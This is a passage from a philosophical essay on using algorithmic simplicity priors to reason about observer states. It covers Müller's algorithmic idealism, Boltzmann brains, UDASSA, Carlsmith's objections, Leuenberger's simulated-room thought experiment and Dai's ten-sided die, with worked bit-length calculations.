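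He also now describes the likelihood as what an agent should believe if it knew its own self state, an idea from the philosopher Philipp Berghofer's account of quantum probabilities. But he still treats the likelihood as a law about what will happen.

The paper opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and run a simulation of it. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a physicalist, tells her this isn't a real question. There is a human being now, a computer will run a simulation later, and she already knows both facts. No one could check the answer from outside, since the simulated person would say she had woken up either way. A milder physicalist might say that the question sometimes has only a vague answer, like the question of whether viruses are alive.

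Müller finds it absurd that we could say nothing about the outcome of an experiment that a person can actually undergo. He argues that the patient will get some result and that something must determine it. But this assumes that there is one patient whose next experience is in question. If the company makes two copies, the doctor can say that there will be two people, each with an experience that ordinary physics and neuroscience explain, and that no further fact makes one of them the patient.

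Müller's own view makes this harder to answer, because he doesn't think that agents are basic either. He considers it meaningless to ask whether a character who meets his older self, as in the *Back to the Future* films, is one observer or two. If that question has no answer, it is unclear why there must always be an answer about which state comes next for a given observer. Müller can treat the succession of states as basic, as other theories treat the motion of particles, but the doctor is then free to reject that assumption.

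The choice of machine adds to the difficulty, because the patient is asking about a single event, for which the family of probabilities can include almost any value. Müller argues that the family can still support rational bets, because its members agree on any simple regularity that has lasted long enough. That would help the patient only if one outcome were so much simpler than the others that it was the most probable on every reasonable machine.

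Quantum theory gives him some support. He cites a thought experiment with four observers, two of whom perform quantum measurements on the sealed laboratories of the other two. If quantum theory predicts the results correctly, no single probability distribution can describe what all four see, unless one gives up either a weak ban on faster-than-light influences or the assumption that the observers choose their measurements freely. This suggests that observers may not all share the same facts, but it doesn't show that there is an objective answer to what each observer will experience next.

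### From birth, state by state, or only now

Whether the record contains signals, experiences or whole states, we must also decide how much of a life it covers. Hutter's record runs from birth. Müller makes the next state depend on the whole sequence of states so far. Finney's observer-moment is a short stretch of time, and anything earlier counts only if it has left a trace in that moment.

Suppose Vera, at forty, has forgotten what she ate for breakfast on a certain day ten years ago, and no trace of it remains. She also clearly remembers getting lost in a department store when she was five, which never happened.

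| Record | The forgotten breakfast | The false memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory signals from birth | A hypothesis must produce its taste and smell | No signals from the store are in the record |
| Every state so far | A hypothesis must produce the memory and then its loss | It first appears years after the supposed event |
| The present state only | No hypothesis has to produce it | It looks like any other memory |

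An ideal reasoner with either of the longer records could tell that Vera was never lost in the store, but Vera can't. If the record is meant to contain her evidence, the longer records include information she doesn't have, and only the present state fits. Programs in which she was lost and programs in which her brother made up the story can both print that state, so their prior weights depend on their lengths. The prior will probably favor programs in which most of her memories are roughly true, because a world that causes memories in a regular way takes many fewer bits to describe. But a few of her memories can still be false in those programs, especially if the present state also contains a memory of a brother who liked to make up stories.

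Müller would also prefer to use the present state. He says in a footnote that it would be more natural for the next state to depend only on the current one, but that how to formulate this is an open problem. The bit model is a sort of compromise, in which each state is the previous state plus one bit. The present state therefore contains the entire history, and the observer never forgets anything. Müller regards this as a defect. It arises because the monotone machine can't erase its output. If it could, the claim that its output begins with x would have no fixed meaning, and the formula for M would break down. His theorems about lasting regularities and shared worlds all rely on records that only grow, so he has yet to prove them for observers who forget.

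*Law without law* explores what forgetting might involve, using the example of an observer in state x who is about to start an experiment. She learns one bit, which takes her to state x1, then loses it and returns to exactly x. If her future depends only on her current state, her chances of observing anything next are the same as they were the first time, including her chances of reading any particular time on a clock, so she can never find out that anything happened.

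Ordinary amnesia seems to work differently. If a drug returned Vera's brain to its exact condition of an hour ago, she would expect the clock to show nine, see ten, and realise that something was wrong. Someone who treats the present state only as evidence can accept this, because Vera has the same evidence both times and it misleads her the second time. If the state also fixes the actual chances, as Müller proposes, she should be as likely to see nine as she was before. A nurse who had stayed in the room would presumably still see her read ten. Müller leaves open how such loops fit with a shared world. He uses them to derive correlations between distant measurements that, like some in quantum physics, break a limit on classical correlations but can't carry messages. The correlations in his worked example are stronger than quantum physics allows, and he admits that the derivation is fairly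 speculative.

### Boltzmann brains

In a large enough universe, matter will sometimes fall by chance into the exact arrangement of a living brain, including memories of a life that never happened. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Most of them would have some bizarre experience next or disintegrate at once. *Law without law* imagines a universe that contains one ordinary person and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in the same state. If we just count, anyone in that state should conclude that they are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

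A record of the signals Vera has received since birth rules out nearly all Boltzmann brains, since a brain that lasts a moment hasn't received forty years of signals. But a Boltzmann brain would have no such record, so using one assumes that Vera isn't a Boltzmann brain, which is what she wants to find out.

A sequence of states has the same weakness. Müller applies the theorem about lasting regularities to a test of whether a state is typical of life on a planet. If all of an observer's many earlier states passed, the next one will very probably pass too, but this conclusion holds only if the earlier states really occurred.

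Using the present state avoids this assumption, because its memories count only as data that a program must print, true or not. Suppose Vera's state contains a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and the regularities of a life on Earth explain a tenth of them. A program that simulates physics, finds a woman looking at a wall and reads her brain then needs about 7.2 billion bits. Nearly all of these specify details that depend on chance, and the physics, the location and the linking law take up a negligible share.

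*Law without law* considers two ways for a program to print the same state by finding a Boltzmann brain. One is to scan the universe and print the first brain-like fluctuation it finds. The instructions are short, but the fluctuation could have almost any content. If all contents are about equally likely, it matches Vera's state with a probability of around 2^(−8 billion), which puts this method 800 million bits behind the ordinary one. The 10^90 copies of Vera's state don't raise this probability, because a universe ten times as large has ten times as many copies but also ten times as many fluctuations that match something else.

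The other way is to search specifically for a fluctuation in Vera's state. The program must then contain a description of that state, and the shortest description may well be the program that simulates her life. In that case, the program for the Boltzmann brain has to simulate the ordinary Vera first and then look elsewhere for a copy. It is longer than the ordinary program only by the search instructions. If they take 100 bits, its weight is 2^(−100) of the ordinary program's, or less than one part in 10^30. That is small enough to ignore, but a margin of 100 bits is far narrower than 800 million bits, and it depends on the choice of machine. Here, too, the number of copies makes no difference, because the program has to pick one, and the weights of all the ways to pick one add up to at most 1.

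So the prior favours programs that read the state from a living person, and someone who rejects Müller's law can still use this comparison to decide what to believe. Müller denies that Vera is either the living woman or one of the fluctuations. In his view she is the state, which the woman and the fluctuations both realise. He thinks she can instead ask whether her next experience will be ordinary, and he answers that it almost certainly will, however many Boltzmann brains there are. He therefore also rejects some cosmologists' attempts to rule out models of the universe on the grounds that we would be Boltzmann brains if those models were true.

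*Algorithmic Idealism* mentions a different objection to those models, from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll argues that if a theory implies that we are probably Boltzmann brains, it also implies that our memories of the evidence for it are probably false, so we have no reason to trust it. If the comparison of program lengths is right, those models don't imply that we are probably Boltzmann brains.

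The comparison favors a world only if the observer's state has enough regularities to offset the added complexity of describing one. One second's experience of a blank red wall may have too few. Vera's whole state also includes a language, hundreds of faces and a memory trace of a dog, so a hypothesis has far more to explain. But Vera can't inspect most of that information. She believes it is there because of what she remembers learning about brains, and if she were a Boltzmann brain, she would never have learned any of that.

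## When the same observation occurs in several places

Boltzmann brains matter little under a simplicity prior because the programs that find them are longer than the program that finds a living person. But if two exact copies of a person are in two similar rooms, the programs that find them may be equally long, in which case the prior wouldn't favor either. Both copies have the same observation, so both programs match it, and the person may care a great deal which program describes their own situation.

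### UDASSA

A proposal for such cases, called UDASSA, came from Wei Dai and Hal Finney's mailing list. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". The second part adapts a principle, which *Summary of UDASSA* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the conscious observers in the universe. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) applies the idea to observer-moments instead of whole observers and uses the universal prior to set the probability of each. An observer-moment whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's is about a thousand times as likely to be one's own.

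Finney says that copies of an observer count, even exact ones. He pictures infinitely many universal machines running all possible programs, and measures the weight of an observer-moment by the fraction of machines that print it. If a world contains two copies of someone, more programs print that person's observer-moment, so it has more weight.

The prior also covers strings that describe no observer. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney admits that his principle seems to suggest that one might be a table or the number 3. A few bits are enough to print the number 3, so it has vastly more weight than any human. He responds by comparing only objects of roughly our nature and complexity. Carlsmith's question of why he isn't a quark applies here too. Finney's restriction excludes quarks, but it doesn't explain why the comparison should include only things like us.

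In 2011 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version that doesn't sample an observer from those in a world. He applies the prior directly to subjective states. He expects the shortest program for his own state to describe a universe and his place in it, but he doesn't conclude that the universe is real, and he says he isn't using a simplicity prior over located observers. Two exact copies then have the same subjective state, which is one string with one probability. The question of which copy you are becomes a question about which programs contribute most of that string's probability.

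### Two cameras and an iron arrow

Suppose engineers duplicate the robot's camera, including its stored footage, while it faces the red wall. They then turn one camera towards a blue wall and the other towards a green one. What should the robot expect in the next frame?

A program that has followed the camera so far needs one more bit to specify which of the two cameras to follow now. The two resulting programs are equally long, so blue and green each get 50% probability. A program that printed both pictures would have to follow two cameras and would fail the filter, because each record contains only one new picture.

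Some people object that a duplicated observer becomes both copies separately, rather than one of them with some uncertainty about which. This is compatible with the calculation, because there will be two records, and the 50% is the probability the prior assigns to each continuation of the record they share.

Suppose a gigantic iron arrow points at the camera that will face the blue wall. A program could find this camera by first finding the arrow. If that takes three bits fewer than giving either camera's coordinates, the arrow program has eight times the weight of each coordinate program. Counting both programs that find it, the camera by the arrow has nine times the other's weight, so the forecast for blue rises to 90%, even though neither camera's footage shows the arrow. The arrow has this effect only if it makes the camera easier to find in the universe as a whole. Once a program has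 found both cameras, choosing between them takes only one bit, and a landmark can hardly reduce that.

When there are very many copies, a landmark can give one copy far more than an equal share of the probability and still leave it improbable. Suppose a trillion computers run the same program on the same input, and a tiny black hole sits beside one of them. Picking a computer by number takes 40 bits. If "the one beside the black hole" takes 25 bits, that computer has about 33,000 times as much weight as any other. But the others together have far more weight, so the chance of being the computer beside the black hole is only about 1 in 30 million.

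The result is different if every computer has its own input. The record of the computer beside the black hole then rules out all the others and leaves only two short descriptions of that computer's position, its number and the landmark. The prior favours the landmark description by about 33,000 to 1. If someone moves the black hole to another computer, the prior predicts that the record will continue with that computer's input. When it doesn't, the filter removes the landmark program.

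### Carlsmith's numbered rooms

Carlsmith doubts that being easy to find should affect what anyone believes. In his example, God creates a million identical men called Joe in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and no Joe knows his number. Suppose the shortest programs find a Joe by his room number in binary. On Carlsmith's illustrative machine, each extra digit divides a program's weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than room 1, so each Joe should think he is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

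Carlsmith uses a bet to show what is wrong with this. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. The number 2 has one more binary digit than 1, so room 1 gets a probability of 75%. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected gain of $5. But someone who accepts the bet at both wakings always loses $40 in total. Carlsmith doesn't believe that he would find himself in room 1 three times out of four.

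The best defence of unequal weights concerns infinite universes. If infinitely many Joes exist, they can't all have the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite instead of 1. The prior avoids this by giving less weight to distant Joes, who have longer addresses. Christiano makes the same point about time. Specifying when an observer lives takes a long number if it is an enormous number of steps after the start of a universe, so the total weight of all observers is finite. Carlsmith accepts this as an advantage and suspects that some inequality is unavoidable in the infinite case. But this gives little reason to bet on room 1 when there are only two rooms.

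So far it makes no difference whether the copies must match in experience or in sensory signals, because the landmarks lie outside both records. But suppose one copy has an unnoticed iron arrow at the edge of its vision. The arrow affects the impulses in its optic nerves, so matching the sensory record rules out the copy without an arrow. If only the experience has to match, and the arrow makes no difference to it, both copies remain, though the one beside the arrow has more weight.

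### Guessing at the shortest programs

The room numbers are only an illustration, and Carlsmith also objects that nobody knows what the shortest extraction programs would use. In his example, God flips a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. The people have the same observations, but their rooms differ in absurd ways, with hats of different sizes and pigeons singing Britney Spears songs.

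Suppose a world has ten people if a fair coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. If the extraction program gives every person in either world the same weight, the chance of heads is 10%. If it picks at random from the people in the world, the ten people in the heads world have the same total weight as the ninety in the tails world, and the chance is 50%. Neither answer is obviously wrong, because the length of a program that picks at random doesn't depend on how many people there are. The program might also use a landmark, such as a hat or a pigeon, to pick someone out. Someone who can't identify the landmarks can reasonably treat the ten people in the heads world alike, but Carlsmith sees no similar default for choosing between heads and tails.

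Christiano used UDASSA to solve a related puzzle, which shows how much depends on such guesses. A computer two atoms thick is simulating a person. Someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both continue the simulation. The puzzle is when a second simulated person appears. Christiano answers that nothing important changes, because each layer already had a program pointing to it before the split, so the thick computer always had the weight of two thin ones. Carlsmith asks why the shortest programs should pick out layers of atoms. If they pick out whole computers, the thick one counts once and the split doubles the total weight.

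### The simulated room

In Leuenberger's thought experiment, a philosopher with no money agrees to a brain scan for a large reward. He waits in a room with a red door and a blue door. The scientist calls by video and says that a supercomputer is now simulating the philosopher's brain, his body and the room. The philosopher talks for a long time to the simulated version, which has his memories, behaves as he does and insists that the philosopher is the simulation. They eventually agree that neither of them knows which one is simulated.

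The scientist then explains that the original gets the money if he leaves through the red door and nothing if he leaves through the blue one. The simulated version dies under torture if it takes the red door and ends painlessly if it takes the blue one. The torture would be so bad that the philosopher should choose blue if the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of his being the original, but red if they are a million to one.

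Leuenberger takes the philosopher's conscious experience as the observation and compares the shortest program that finds it in the brain with the shortest one that finds it in the computer. Each program has four parts.

| Part of the program | Brain compared with computer |
| --- | --- |
| Computes the history of the universe | The same, since both are in one universe |
| Finds the mind in that history | A small difference, since picking one mind out of many takes few bits |
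| Works out the mind's computations from physical events | Longer for the computer |
| Derives the experience from those computations | Almost the same, since the two minds function alike |

The third part is decisive. For both the brain and the computer, the program must first recognise moving electric charges. Leuenberger thinks that in a brain, this comes close to describing the activity of the neurons. In the computer, the charges only represent binary digits, so the program must also interpret the digits as numbers, and the numbers as the positions, shapes and voltages of simulated cells.

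If this takes 20 extra bits, the odds are about a million to one in favor of the philosopher being the original. Leuenberger expects the difference to be much larger, because software usually has a complexity far greater than 20 bits. The philosopher leaves through the red door and takes the money.

Leuenberger had applied the same reasoning in his 2017 paper to Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that if simulated people vastly outnumber the others, we are probably simulated. He multiplies the ratio of the two populations by the ratio of their average weights:

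odds of being simulated = (number simulated / number not simulated) × (average weight if simulated / average weight if not)

If there are a thousand simulated people for every non-simulated person, and being simulated has a 20-bit disadvantage, the odds of being simulated are about 1 to 1,000. The odds would be even if there were about a million simulated people for every non-simulated person.

### Is software harder to read than neurons?

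Leuenberger doesn't estimate the length of either reading program, and the simulator's complexity is a poor guide to the difference between them. The simulator's code is part of the universe that the first part of the program computes, so the extraction program can look it up there, just as it could look up an encryption key in another galaxy. Locating the code might take around 340 bits, by the earlier count of coordinates, plus the bits needed for a rule for using it. A simulator with millions of lines of code therefore needn't add millions of bits. Still, a few hundred extra bits would be more than enough to make the philosopher go through the red door.

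The larger doubt is about reading the brain, because charges move across membranes all over the body, including in the muscles and the heart. To read neurons from a raw list of particles, a program has to work out where each cell ends and which voltage changes count as signals. A program reading the simulator can skip much of this work, because the simulator stores a voltage for each piece of simulated membrane. Memory chips are also so regular that one rule can read billions of memory cells. A program that has found the chips and knows the data format might therefore need fewer bits than one that reads living tissue.

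That would reverse the odds, and the philosopher should then leave through the blue door. Nobody has written either program, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain. A different universal machine could also cancel a difference of 20 bits. Leuenberger concedes that the choice would be harder with specialised hardware whose circuits work like neurons without complex software, but it may be harder with ordinary software too.

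If the observation is a single moment of sensory signals, the program no longer has to derive an experience and only has to read the sensory nerves or their simulated counterparts. The uncertainty remains because the program still has to read either tissue or software.

If the record includes the philosopher's signals from birth, the original has a shorter program than the copy, even if software is slightly easier to read than neurons. The computer received none of his signals before the scan, so a program for the copy has to follow the living philosopher until then, switch to the computer and start reading software. A program for the original just keeps following the philosopher. But this treats the philosopher's childhood as part of the copy's record. If the copy's record starts with the simulation, the philosopher would have to know whether he is the copy before he could say how long his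 record is.

A record of the philosopher's whole brain state might be enough to tell whether he is simulated, without comparing lengths. Leuenberger points out in the 2017 paper that any simulation feasible to run has to approximate, so most simulated brain states would differ in some detail from any real one. The philosopher's brain state would then contain enough information to show whether he is simulated, though he couldn't use it.

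### Probability or amount of consciousness?

Leuenberger also concludes from the same numbers that probability is proportional to the quantity of consciousness. If a thousand people are at one place and ten at another, someone who knows nothing else is a hundred times as likely to be at the first place, which also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. A mind that is a millionth as likely as another to be one's own would then have about a millionth as much consciousness.

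He considers whether this number is the probability that the mind is conscious at all or the amount of consciousness it has. He prefers the second interpretation, because the first allows for a person who believes they are conscious and is completely wrong. On his view, a realistic digital copy of a brain would be far less conscious than the original, despite behaving the same way. Uploading oneself might then be worthless, and forcing one's digital copies to do tedious work might be almost harmless.

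The example of the two places doesn't suggest that anyone at the first place is more conscious than the people at the second. The first place contains more consciousness because it contains more people. A probability can measure how likely one is to be a certain person without measuring anything about that person.

Putting a landmark, such as an iron arrow, beside a copy increases that copy's weight. If weight is only a probability, the arrow changes how the copies should bet, which is already odd. If weight is an amount of consciousness, putting an arrow next to someone with a toothache makes the pain greater, even though the person feels and says exactly what they would have without it. The amount of consciousness would also depend on the choice of universal machine.

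Dai raised a similar problem for Christiano's thick computer. Suppose a simulated person has to choose between moving to a computer half as thick and a coin flip that ends the simulation if it lands tails. Both options halve the expected weight, so someone who valued only weight should be indifferent, but few people would be. Dai has wondered whether the weight measures how much an observer-moment exists or only how much one cares about it. If it measures care, it can depend on things other than program length. But Carlsmith objects that caring less about a person because they are hard to locate is a kind of prejudice.

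Reading the weight as an amount of consciousness also requires that the observation be an experience. The prior gives a weight to a camera's footage too, and nobody thinks that weight measures how conscious the camera is. If the observation is a set of sensory signals, the weight can be read only as probability or care.

### Müller on emulated minds

If the original and the simulation are in the same observer state, Müller would reject the question of which one the philosopher is, as he did with Vera and the Boltzmann brains. The philosopher can still ask what will happen after he opens the red door. The answer depends on how much weight the prior gives to money and to torture as continuations of his state, and therefore on the same unknown program lengths. Müller and Leuenberger could therefore recommend the same door while disagreeing about what the odds describe.

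They disagree more sharply about the ethics. *Law without law* argues that starting a simulation doesn't create an observer and stopping it doesn't kill one, because observer states are abstract patterns that exist whether or not the simulation runs. On this view, running the simulation matters ethically only if it affects someone's chances of suffering.

Suppose a simulation is about to torture a guinea pig called Alice. Müller sees no harm in running it if it is closed, meaning that it takes in nothing from outside except perhaps random bits. Alice's state may still be too simple for the simulation to be a good guide to her future. If it is complex enough, her chance of suffering is high because a simple program leads from her state to the suffering, and that is a mathematical fact whether or not anyone runs the program. Müller compares running it to watching a documentary about a war.

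In an open simulation, people outside intervene regularly or talk to Alice. Their world then leaves patterns in her states, so the best short program for those states includes these people. Their decisions then affect her chances, so torturing her is wrong.

*Algorithmic Idealism* describes a single intervention in a simulation, in which someone places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of Charlie, a simulated woman. The person watching the screen will soon see her astonished. But Charlie's state just before contained no hint of a rabbit, so the probabilities of what she will experience next are unchanged, and she will probably go on living in a world without one. The person at the screen is now watching a probabilistic changeling, whose future is a poor guide to Charlie's.

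Müller therefore also rejects the simulation argument's step from the number of simulated people to the probability of being one. He asks instead whether a person should expect to see something that would reveal a simulation, such as the Moon turning into a laughing face. Induction from an ordinary life makes that very unlikely, however many simulations are running. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) also concludes that the number of simulations doesn't determine these chances. It calls the claim about shutting simulations down a counterintuitive prediction of the theory, one that computer science and physics alone don't support.

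That caution matters in practice because anyone who doubts that observer states exist and follow one another without a physical process has no reason to think a closed simulation of torture is harmless.

A long sensory record would give the same result as the observer state in the rabbit case, because Charlie's past signals don't hint at a rabbit either. The two give different results if the programmer edits Charlie's memory directly. The edit immediately changes her observer state, and therefore her chances, but adds nothing to her sensory record.

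### Dai's ten-sided die

Dai later gave up UDASSA, and explains one reason with a story in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007). A scientist has uploaded someone's mind to a computer, destroying the brain. The prisoner can never leave, but can win financial support for their family by correctly guessing whether a ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, the scientist makes 90 duplicates of the prisoner before the prisoner answers. All the copies run identically, so they give the same answer.

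Dai treats the ten results as ten equally weighted universes. The universe with a 0 contains 91 copies, and the other nine contain one each. If every copy has the same weight, the prisoner should be 91% sure that the die shows 0. But answering "no" supports the family in nine universes and answering "yes" supports it in one, so Dai would answer "no". He concludes that the number of copies is irrelevant here and that one should think directly about the outcomes one cares about.

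Finney replied that the copies could be allowed to diverge for hours or days until they were 91 different people. Each person would then find it compelling to think they were in the larger group, but would still answer "no" for the family's sake. He concluded that the choice doesn't show that the 91% is wrong. Dai agreed with this description, but saw no use for a probability that people would ignore even when they found it convincing. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, noted that the family isn't duplicated with the prisoner, and that the problem would change if it were or if the reward were selfish.

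The 91% can lead to Dai's answer if the copies share the credit for a payment. In the universe with a 0, 91 copies together earn one payment, so each gets 1/91 of the credit. Answering "yes" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91, or 0.01 of a payment, and answering "no" is worth 0.09, which gives the nine-to-one ratio Dai wanted. So the story doesn't refute UDASSA as an account of what to believe, but it shows that one can't use those beliefs to make a decision without also working out how many copies are making it.

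The figure of 91% also assumes that the prior gives a duplicate as much weight as someone who was never copied. This is plausible if the observation is a single moment of experience or of sensory signals, because a program can locate any copy directly by its coordinates. If the observation is a record of sensory signals from birth, the program has to connect the copy to the earlier life. If it starts at the prisoner's birth and follows the signals forward, it divides its weight among the 91 copies at the duplication, and the chance of a 0 stays at 10%. If it starts from one of the copies and traces the signals back, each copy gets a full share, and the chance is 91% again.

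Both kinds of program print the whole record, so both count. The chance of a 0 is about 84% if they are equally long, and about 11% if the forward program is ten bits shorter.
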